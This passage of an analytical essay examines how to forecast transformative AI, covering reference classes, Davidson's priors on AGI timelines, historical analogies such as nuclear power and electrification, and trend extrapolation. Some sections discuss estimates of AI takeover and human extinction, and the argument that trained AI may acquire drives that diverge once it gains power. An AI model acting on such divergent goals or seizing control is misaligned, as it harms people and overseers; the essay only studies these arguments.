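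Hanson protested in the comments that he had engaged with the details at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He regards outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use concepts close to the surface, such as growth rates, while inside views use deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to know how well earlier forecasters had done when they used the concepts Yudkowsky preferred, "intelligence" and "self-improving".

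Yudkowsky is right that the cases in each of the three classes are far less alike than balls in a barrel. But causal reasoning about unprecedented technology isn't backed by experiments either, and it is vague. For example, the prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly doesn't include a date, so it is no help in judging whether to expect transformative AI in ten years or two hundred.

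### What people mean by the outside view

Part of the disagreement is about the term "outside view." Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now use it for many different methods. His list includes extending trends, averaging several models, adjusting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods benefit from the term's good reputation, although the research behind that reputation did not test them.

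Kokotajlo had heard someone say that people must use the outside view to understand AGI take-off because no one has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many take-offs to count. He suggests that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they are using instead. He describes an analogy as like a reference class but with lower standards, since it may have few cases and weak similarities. Hanson's four transitions fit this description of an analogy well.

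A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that distinguishing between inside and outside views had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer only wanted people to pause and say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger version. The milder advice seems sufficient, because someone who says "this sounds like science fiction to me" instead of "the outside view makes this unlikely" is unlikely to be mistaken for citing a statistic.

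### Classes for an AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) responds to the objection about reference class tennis by using six classes together: newly dominant species, other alleged threats of extinction, governments and corporations, past inventions, present AI systems, and defective consumer products. He uses them to estimate how badly things might go with superhuman AI, not how soon it will arrive. Depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, the prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the prior for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 per cent.

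Much of this spread comes from the choice of which species to count, as the class of newly dominant species shows. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, which suggests that a species faced with a more intelligent newcomer has a 50 per cent chance of extinction. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other ape has ever caused an extinction. He gets 6 per cent if he divides the same 50 per cent by the eight species of great ape, and 0.1 per cent if he divides it by about 450 species of primate.

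The division by 450 is hard to defend, because people who fear superhuman AI expect it to surpass humans, and the record of lemurs has little to do with that. Freitas-Groff suspects that the figures from this class are, if anything, too low, but he notes that they could be too high because humans may get to design the AI.

Known threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons give a much lower figure, averaging about 1 in 20,000 over fifty years. Unlike AI, though, an asteroid does not pursue goals or respond to what people do to stop it.

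Past inventions are perhaps the most natural reference class, but none has caused extinction, so the estimate can't come from the observed frequency alone. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that starts the count with half a catastrophe and half a harmless outcome. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance of catastrophe from the next is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven cases give about 6 per cent and eighty give about 0.6 per cent, close to the ends of the range he reports. The number of cases depends on whether one counts threatening inventions individually or in broad categories, but the initial half-catastrophe is an assumption either way.

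Past warnings of human extinction, which a sceptic might want to count, are a biased reference class because nobody could be alive to record a warning that came true. A long record without extinctions is also compatible with considerable danger. If seven independent threats had each carried a 48 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1 in 100 chance of surviving them all. It would be more informative to count how many of the feared mechanisms turned out to be physically impossible and how many remain possible but have not happened, since survivors can observe that difference. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not, so that fear belongs in the first group. A severe nuclear winter belongs in the second.

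Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and weights the classes by judgement, most heavily species and then known threats. He still thinks the exercise is useful in a way Yudkowsky's complaint overlooks, because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who puts extinction at 15 per cent is probably thinking about what humans did to other animals. People can then argue about whether that comparison is fair, which is at least more specific than arguing about whether 15 per cent feels too high.

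### A prior from years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) examines how much we can infer from the failure to build AGI so far. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears only how much effort researchers are making and that AGI has not yet arrived.

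Davidson starts with Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The rule adds two imaginary earlier trials, one a success and one a failure. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project.

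His solution is to change the imaginary trials. If the chance of success in the first year is *p*, suppose there had already been 1/*p* trials with one success among them. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/p}$$

and the chance of another failure is one minus this. To find the chance of failing for *m* more years, multiply the yearly chances of failure together:

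$$\frac{n+1/p-1}{n+1/p} \times \frac{n+1/p}{n+1/p+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{n+m+1/p-2}{n+m+1/p-1} = \frac{n+1/p-1}{n+m+1/p-1}$$

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. Subtracting the result from one gives the chance of success at some point in those *m* years:

$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1/p - 1}$$

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, *n* is 64 and *m* is 16. Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20 per cent, over that period. A first-year chance of 1/300 gives 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

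The formula also shows why decades of failure matter less than sceptics might expect. By 2020, 64 failures should have cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66 for someone who began with Laplace's figure, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 for someone who expected a long wait from the start. Davidson points out that an estimate for 2036 much below 5 per cent must come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

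So nearly everything depends on *p*, and to choose it Davidson needs reference classes after all. He uses four.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
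| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class draws on 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. They are all successes, so Davidson lowers his cautious estimate to allow for projects that failed. The second class is a check on the method. If scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and nobody expects any of them within a decade, the yearly chance for each must be small. For the third class, he counts only two past transformations. The data are best for the conjectures, but proving a theorem may be nothing like building AGI. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range for *p* from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5 and 9 per cent.

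One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's model by the research group Epoch AI, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. That is true of the year 1956 by itself, but *p* can be restated as a claim about a longer period. A value of 1/300 means a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years of effort, and people can have reasonable opinions about that. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, which makes early success very unlikely. If nobody knows how many steps remain, the yearly probabilities in these models come within a factor of two of those in his simpler model after a few decades.

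The estimate also depends on the year in which counting starts. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, which would add thousands of failures and reduce the chance by 2036 to about 0.2 per cent. Davidson answers that a year in the Bronze Age contained less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights each year by its progress, the period before 1956 counts as a few hundred years at most, and the estimate with *p* at 1/300 is about 3 per cent.

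### Counting effort and computation

Calendar years are an odd unit for measuring research, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second version therefore counts each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI as one trial. If AI research had grown at 4.3 per cent a year, like American research as a whole, this would give the same answer as counting calendar years. Davidson assumes about 11 per cent, based on the number of published papers. This puts more trials in each year and raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent.

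A third version counts each 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. Davidson expected many such increases by 2036, because computing power was becoming cheaper and developers were spending much more on it. His central estimate on this version is 15 per cent.

To combine the versions, Davidson sets weights by intuition, giving each version 30 per cent and leaving 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then moves some weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. The result is an 8 per cent probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18, and 20 per cent by 2100, the figure Karnofsky uses. Much of the rise from 4 to 8 per cent comes from assuming that progress depends on effort and computation. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a theory about AI, so the estimate no longer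 rests only on a count of past cases.

### What the years since 2021 change

Six more years without AGI raise *n* to 70 and leave ten years until the end of 2036. If *p* is still 1/300, the calendar version now gives 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. The figure has fallen almost entirely because fewer years are left. For the next 16 years it is 16/385, still about 4 per cent.

For computation, the answer depends on how much growth is still to come. One of Davidson's calculations puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7 per cent if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and at 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion. He also expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper, so these runs would use about 2,000 times and 2 million times the computation behind GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Suppose the largest runs have already grown a thousandfold. The same kind of formula, applied to tenfold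 increases in computation instead of years, gave that growth only about a 6 per cent chance of producing AGI, so its failure to do so is weak evidence. But if growth stops at the lower of Davidson's two levels, the remaining chance of AGI by 2036 is less than 1 per cent. If growth continues to the higher level, the chance is about 7 per cent.

None of these figures reflects what AI systems can do. The person in isolation is told "not yet" in both 2020 and 2026, and learns nothing about the difference between GPT-3 and agents that can complete a day's work. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his method and grants that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Given the systems of 2026, leaving it out may well make them too low. A prior of 2.6 per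 cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach even odds, and a prior of 8 per cent needs about 12. These ratios are high, but far below the thousands or millions that a sceptic might require on first hearing the prediction.

### Tests for a usable class

A good reference class exists before anyone poses the question it is used to answer. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list, one participant argued that people who look for a class after posing their question, perhaps with an answer already in mind, will let that answer decide which cases seem relevant. On this participant's account, a real outside view is one that can be looked up in a statistical paper or obtained from an expert in the field. Records of completed coursework meet this standard, but the classes of taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky do not, because each of them assembled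 a class for an argument already under way.

The cases should also have similar causes, as in Yudkowsky's barrel example. Similarity is a matter of degree. Attempts by scientific fields to build difficult technologies are more like the attempt to build AGI than the evolution of brains is, because they involve researchers, funding and problems that may not have solutions.

A base rate has to include failures as well as successes. A list of famous inventions makes ambitious research look almost certain to succeed, just as a list of failed prophecies makes every large prediction look foolish. In a base rate for AGI, the missing cases are probably technologies that scientists tried for decades to build and then abandoned. These are hard to find because few people write histories of them.

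One way to test a base rate is to change the boundary of the class slightly. If replacing "great apes" with "primates" changes the answer by a factor of more than fifty, the number mostly reflects the choice of words. Changing the starting assumption is a similar test. Two people who start with different assumptions will end up close together if they have thousands of past cases to learn from, but roughly where they began if they have only two past transformations, or no past extinctions.

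No proposed reference class for transformative AI passes all these tests, but a class that fails some of them can still make extreme positions hard to defend. Davidson thinks a first-year chance of AGI below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify, given how often scientific fields have achieved their central aims, as would one above 1/50, given how long they usually took. If the calendar version starts counting in 1956, those limits put the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 at about 0.5 to 12 per cent.

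## Single past cases used as analogies

People often argue from a single past case, although one case can't give a base rate. Proponents cite Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed nuclear power nine years before the first reactor ran. Sceptics cite fusion power, which its supporters have promised since the 1950s. Either case is evidence about AI only if the features it shares with AI affected the outcome.

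### How to test an analogy

An analogy compares a source, which people already know about, with a target, which they want to know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The known likenesses between source and target are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not hold for the target, and the argument's conclusion is one of these.

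The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in a table, with a column for each case and a row for each feature. Thomas Reid, for example, argued in 1785 that other planets might support life. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon, and Earth has life, so perhaps Mars does too. The rows show how alike the planets are. Hesse said that one must also look down the column for the known case, here Earth, and ask whether the shared features help to cause the one being inferred, here life. Reid gave no reason to think that having a moon helps to produce life.

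Simply counting similarities can mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity doesn't make life on present-day Mars more probable.

Hesse's causal condition is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, only that they occurred together. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, therefore requires a clear connection, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical, and no critical difference that breaks it in the target. Applying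 his test means explaining why something happened in the source, listing what the explanation relies on, and checking whether the target lacks any of it.

This procedure can be used to criticise analogies but not to score them. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule of analogy exists and that each argument rests on facts about its own subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal schema. An analogy may be meant to show only that an idea deserves investigation, or it may be meant to show that the idea is probable, which requires a much stronger argument.

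### Nuclear energy from 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine", according to the next day's Times. People who quote the word usually leave out his reason. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released tens of times the energy of the proton that caused it, but fewer than one proton in ten million split an atom, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about this method, which has never powered anything. He may have been less dismissive in private. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject because it might matter for defence.

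Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the newspaper report and looked for a way around the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and because neutrons have no electric charge, nuclei do not repel them. Szilard realised that if a neutron split an atom, and the atom then released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms. If each split causes *k* further splits on average, the number in the *n*th generation is

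$$k^n$$

The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows until something stops it if *k* is above one. If *k* is 2, a single neutron leads to about 10²⁴ splits in the eightieth generation, so the low hit rate that made Rutherford's method hopeless would no longer matter.

Szilard had a mechanism but did not know which element would make it work. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent years investigating the wrong elements. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, and suggested withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. When Szilard heard, he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

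| Date | What physicists knew | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 1933 | Nuclei hold a great deal of energy, and neutrons can enter them | A process that keeps itself going |
| 1934 | A chain reaction would keep itself going (Szilard's idea) | An element that would sustain one |
| January 1939 | Neutrons split uranium | The number of neutrons that each split releases |
| April 1939 | Each split releases two or more neutrons on average | A design in which enough of them split more uranium |
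| December 1942 | A reactor in Chicago works, with *k* at about 1.0006 | A power station |

Proponents usually want to conclude that transformative AI could arrive soon even though eminent people dismiss it. The first step in applying Bartha's test is to explain why Rutherford's dismissal failed so quickly. Physicists already knew that the energy existed. Szilard thought of a chain reaction, and Hahn and Strassmann came upon an element that allowed it. Several teams could then measure the decisive quantity within weeks, and a government at war paid for the rest. This explanation doesn't depend on Rutherford's fame or the nine-year gap.

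Some of these causes have counterparts in AI. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, much as Cockcroft and Walton's experiment showed that nuclei contain energy. AI is also well funded. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025.

AI that does AI research is the obvious counterpart to a chain reaction, since each improved system could help to build the next. This is the most important similarity between the two cases, but also the least certain. Physics fixes how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and earlier splits do not make later ones harder until the fuel heats up or runs down. Research, however, may well get harder as it advances, as Bloom's figures on falling productivity suggest, so a process that began with *k* above one could drop below it. No one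 knows what to measure in AI to settle whether the process can sustain itself, as the neutron count did for uranium in 1939.

How much the case supports proponents also depends on which year of it they compare with 2026, and the history of physics can't be used to settle that. In 1933 Szilard's idea deserved attention but not much confidence, and five years later even he had nearly given up. Szilard recalled that in early 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at ten per cent, and Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not a remote possibility if it meant they might die of it. By late April the prediction was based on a measurement, and much of what remained was engineering. Someone who thinks larger versions of present AI methods will be enough is comparing today with the end of April 1939. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is many innovations away, is comparing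 today with the time before Szilard's idea.

AI is easier to judge than nuclear energy was, because AI systems already do useful work and people can watch them improve, whereas no reactor produced any useful power before the chain reaction worked. But a critic of AI could still be partly right in the way Rutherford was, correct that today's methods will fail but wrong that nobody will find others.

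### Powered flight

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, is another sceptic whom proponents like to quote. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he asked in The Independent whether flight might be one of the problems that people can never solve. His argument was only about what people could do with the materials and engines they had, although later writers often say he claimed to have proved flight impossible. In McClure's Magazine in 1901, he had written that carrying even one man at will would require a new metal or a new force.

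Newcomb reasoned correctly from geometry that if a flying machine doubles in every dimension, its wing area grows fourfold and its weight eightfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He therefore thought that birds and insects proved little about machines big enough to carry people. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if its engine is powerful enough for its weight. Newcomb's mistake was to assume that no available engine and frame would be good enough.

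The Wrights' glider was better evidence than Newcomb's general argument, and someone who knew about it had good reason to doubt that argument before December 1903. In 1902 the Wrights had made hundreds of flights in a glider that carried a man, some longer than 600 feet, and had largely solved the problem of control. They still needed a light engine and good propellers. Wilbur later recalled that even he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

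Proponents often say that brains are to AI what birds were to aeroplanes. Brains are the better precedent, because a human brain already has human-level intelligence, whereas a bird is much smaller than an aeroplane. But brains show only that such intelligence is possible. Birds had been flying for more than 100 million years before anyone built an aeroplane, so their existence did not help predict when someone would. The Wrights' glider was a better guide to the date, because it showed how much of the problem they had already solved. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane did not begin until 1914, so even a correct forecast of the first flight would have been a poor forecast of when flight would change how people travelled.

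### Fusion power and the lunar base

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades people would learn to release energy in a controlled way from fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA had probably achieved this, but a few months later they admitted that the neutrons they had detected came from something else. By 1975 there was still no fusion power station.

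Proponents see birds as proof that flight was possible and brains as proof that AI is. Fusion had similar proof in the sun and, from 1952, the hydrogen bomb. Such proof therefore doesn't help distinguish a technology that will arrive soon from one that will not. Fusion was delayed because hot gas escaped from magnetic fields in ways that early researchers had not expected, because each larger machine cost more and took longer to build, and because money was short. In 1976 the American government's energy research agency estimated how soon fusion would arrive at different levels of spending. It thought the lowest level might never produce a working plant, and actual spending later fell below that level.

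Lack of money is less likely to cause a long delay for AI than for fusion, because AI companies can sell systems that do only some of a person's work, while a fusion company cannot sell part of a power station. These sales help to pay for the next system, and customers discover what the present one does badly. Selling partial systems does not help much, however, if the last step requires an idea that nobody has had.

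The lunar base failed because the US government no longer wanted to pay for it. A task group advising President Nixon proposed the base in 1969, along with a journey to Mars. American engineers already knew how to land people on the moon, but the last Apollo astronauts left in 1972 and nobody went back for decades. A sceptic who cites fusion is therefore warning that AI may meet unexpected technical obstacles, while one who cites the lunar base is warning that investors or governments may lose interest. Evidence that AI research is going well is relevant only to the first concern.

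### Electricity and the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor use a past case to predict how quickly a working technology will spread. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. The technologies they call "normal" include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limits. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as the historical analogy.

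The best-known account of that process is the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which turned a shaft that drove every machine through belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Fat Tail Daily's *Mind the Gap* (2026), an investors' newsletter that retells David's account, notes that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. The larger gains came in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. David found that the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half of the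 speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in that decade. DeLong's summary, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, is that reorganising factories around the dynamo took nearly half a century.

This analogy does better on Bartha's test than the others because David explained the delay. The full benefits of electricity came only after owners rebuilt their factories, and owners had good reason to wait while their steam-age equipment still worked. The same explanation fits other technologies. The IMF (2025) cites research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts showing that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because workers first had to move into factories.

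Even so, the analogy with electricity can support more than one forecast. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only until everyone had them, while the dynamo's effects lasted much longer. Computers are a less encouraging precedent than steam or the dynamo, and the economist Paul Krugman asks in a 2026 primer why the gains from them seem to have lasted only ten years.

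One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI, unlike electricity, can spread without new wiring. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 per cent of students at an elite college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, partly because they already had the devices and could use it for free. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reports that 40 per cent of American employees used it at work, up from 20 per cent two years earlier. It adds that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households.

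These figures show a difference from electricity, but it may not be critical. David's factories were slow even where they could buy electricity, because the owners had to reorganise them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, make a similar point by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they may not use it for much. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Those numbers are now old, and people could change these habits faster than owners could change a factory building.

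*AI and the Two Margins of Work* counts fourteen years from breakthrough to first usable product for electricity, and six for both computers and AI. From first product to mass standard, it counts about four years for both computers and AI. The comparison depends heavily on the chosen milestones. The paper treats GPT-2, a 2019 language model that few people outside research ever used, as the first usable AI product. For electricity, it chooses an 1896 transmission line from Niagara, although Edison had been selling electricity in New York since 1882.

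A more serious reply to David's study, from Sarma and colleagues, is that capable AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system might plan a firm's reorganisation, write software to connect itself with older systems, and train the staff. This difference breaks the analogy if factories were slow to electrify mainly because few people knew how to rebuild them, but much of the analogy still holds if the reason was that buildings were expensive and owners were cautious.

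Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. They point to American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells Yascha Mounk that AI now writes most of software engineers' code, but that engineers still decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it, and that their numbers are still growing. Mounk objects that new companies designed around AI from the start might not need people for those tasks. The history of electrification partly supports him, because a firm building a new factory could choose the better layout without scrapping an old one. But new factories took decades to replace most of the old ones.

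The analogy is weaker as a guide to how large the change will eventually be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually and AI could still be unlike past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies a likely critical difference. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that too. David's study offers little evidence on this question because factory motors did not do mental work.

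Since 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the claim about bottlenecks but become more interested in the main threat to it, AI that improves itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they explained that they seldom discussed self-improvement because it would not remove the external limits. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. In November 2026 they announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and one of their four lines of research is measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is a better way to find out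 whether electricity is still a good comparison than further study of its history.

### Evolution as a model of training

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare the mechanism of natural selection with that of AI training. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them appetites that tended to lead to descendants in the conditions of the time, rather than a simple desire for descendants. Those appetites now lead people to eat ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters to improve its score. A network might likewise acquire drives that earn good scores in training but lead to different behaviour once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences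 are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, think this comparison is the wrong one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network, which makes the final result hard to predict from the original goal. They argue that ordinary AI training is more like learning within a lifetime, where training does produce what it aims for. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

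This objection identifies a difference that could break the analogy. Whether it does depends on why human appetites diverged from reproduction. If the reason was that selection could affect behaviour only through genes, it does not apply to gradient descent. But selection also acted on appetites only through their results in the conditions our ancestors lived in, and gradient descent has a similar limitation. If two different drives would produce the same behaviour throughout training, they would get the same scores, so control over every parameter would not help to select one over the other.

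The comparison with upbringing also has gaps. A child's brain has inherited social feelings that help it learn from other people. A network starts without them, though it learns from a vast amount of human writing. The lending example also favours the comparison, because the person still lives among people who condemn lending. A better test would be whether the belief survives a move to a city full of bankers. Many people keep their childhood values in a new place, but many others lose them.

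Barnett and colleagues therefore weaken the analogy with evolution but do not offer one that justifies confidence. Evolution still supports the modest claim that good behaviour in training may not continue in very different conditions, but not the stronger claim of "vanishingly unlikely", which would require knowing that the relevant causes are the same in both cases. Researchers can now train networks and see how they behave in new conditions, and the results should count for more than either comparison.

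### Which cases people remember

Even a well-matched case can mislead if people chose it for its outcome. Rutherford's remark is famous because it turned out to be wrong. Few people can name the physicists who doubted the cold fusion claims of 1989, because their doubts proved correct. *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, collects only expert pronouncements that turned out badly, so a reader could easily conclude that experts are usually wrong.

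Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed technologies, and ten of the technologies later succeed. A writer collects nine of the ten mistaken dismissals, because they make good stories, and two of the 90 correct ones. Readers then see experts who were wrong nine times out of eleven, though the experts' overall error rate was one in ten.

The likelihood ratio gives the same warning. If experts are wrong in only 5 per cent of their dismissals, the chance of finding at least one mistake among 100 independent dismissals is

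$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

If experts are wrong half the time, the chance of finding a mistaken dismissal like Rutherford's is practically one. A proponent could therefore find such a case whether experts are reliable or not, so finding one barely helps to tell which they are. It does refute the view that an expert's dismissal settles the matter.

Sceptics benefit from a similar bias. People remember predictions of fusion power and lunar bases partly because they are still waiting for them, while a technology that arrived on time soon becomes ordinary and people forget it was once a prediction. Correct predictions can mislead too. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells had a scientist release atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction. If enough novels give dates for future inventions, some will be nearly right by luck.

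The remedy, as with reference classes, is to choose cases by a rule before looking at how they turned out. One such rule is to use every item on a published list of forecasts. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, including permanent moon bases and home computers. Someone who uses the whole list has to include both and decide in advance what would count as each innovation having arrived.

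Even with a rule, somebody could pick a list because it contains their favourite case, since we already know how the famous cases ended. The result would be another round of reference class tennis. Using several lists helps, as does letting someone with no stake in the answer choose them. Lists of promised technologies are also easier to find than lists of dismissed ones, because experts rarely write down their reasons for ignoring an idea. To learn how often a dismissal like Rutherford's turns out to be wrong, someone would have to search old journals and newspapers for every dismissal, including those of inventions that nobody now remembers.

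## Extending trends into the future

Trends are easier to test than analogies. In a method called hindcasting, a forecaster extends a trend using only the data available in some past year, then compares the result with what happened. A trend forecast assumes that whatever has been driving a change will keep driving it at about the same rate. The forecaster doesn't need to know the cause, which is useful for AI because there is no tested theory.

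### How well past trends held

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the yearly costs and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas for how costs fall. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. (The original law was that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.) Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison, which suggests that a formula that fits past data well may not predict future data well.

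The forecasts also became much less precise the further ahead they went. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a steady drift plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error should grow roughly in proportion to

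$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The *τ* term is there because shocks accumulate, and the *τ*²/*m* term because the forecaster may have misjudged the drift. With five past changes, the sum of the two terms is 10 at five years and 100 at twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of that sum, so it becomes about three times as large. With sixteen past changes, the sum is only 45 at twenty years.

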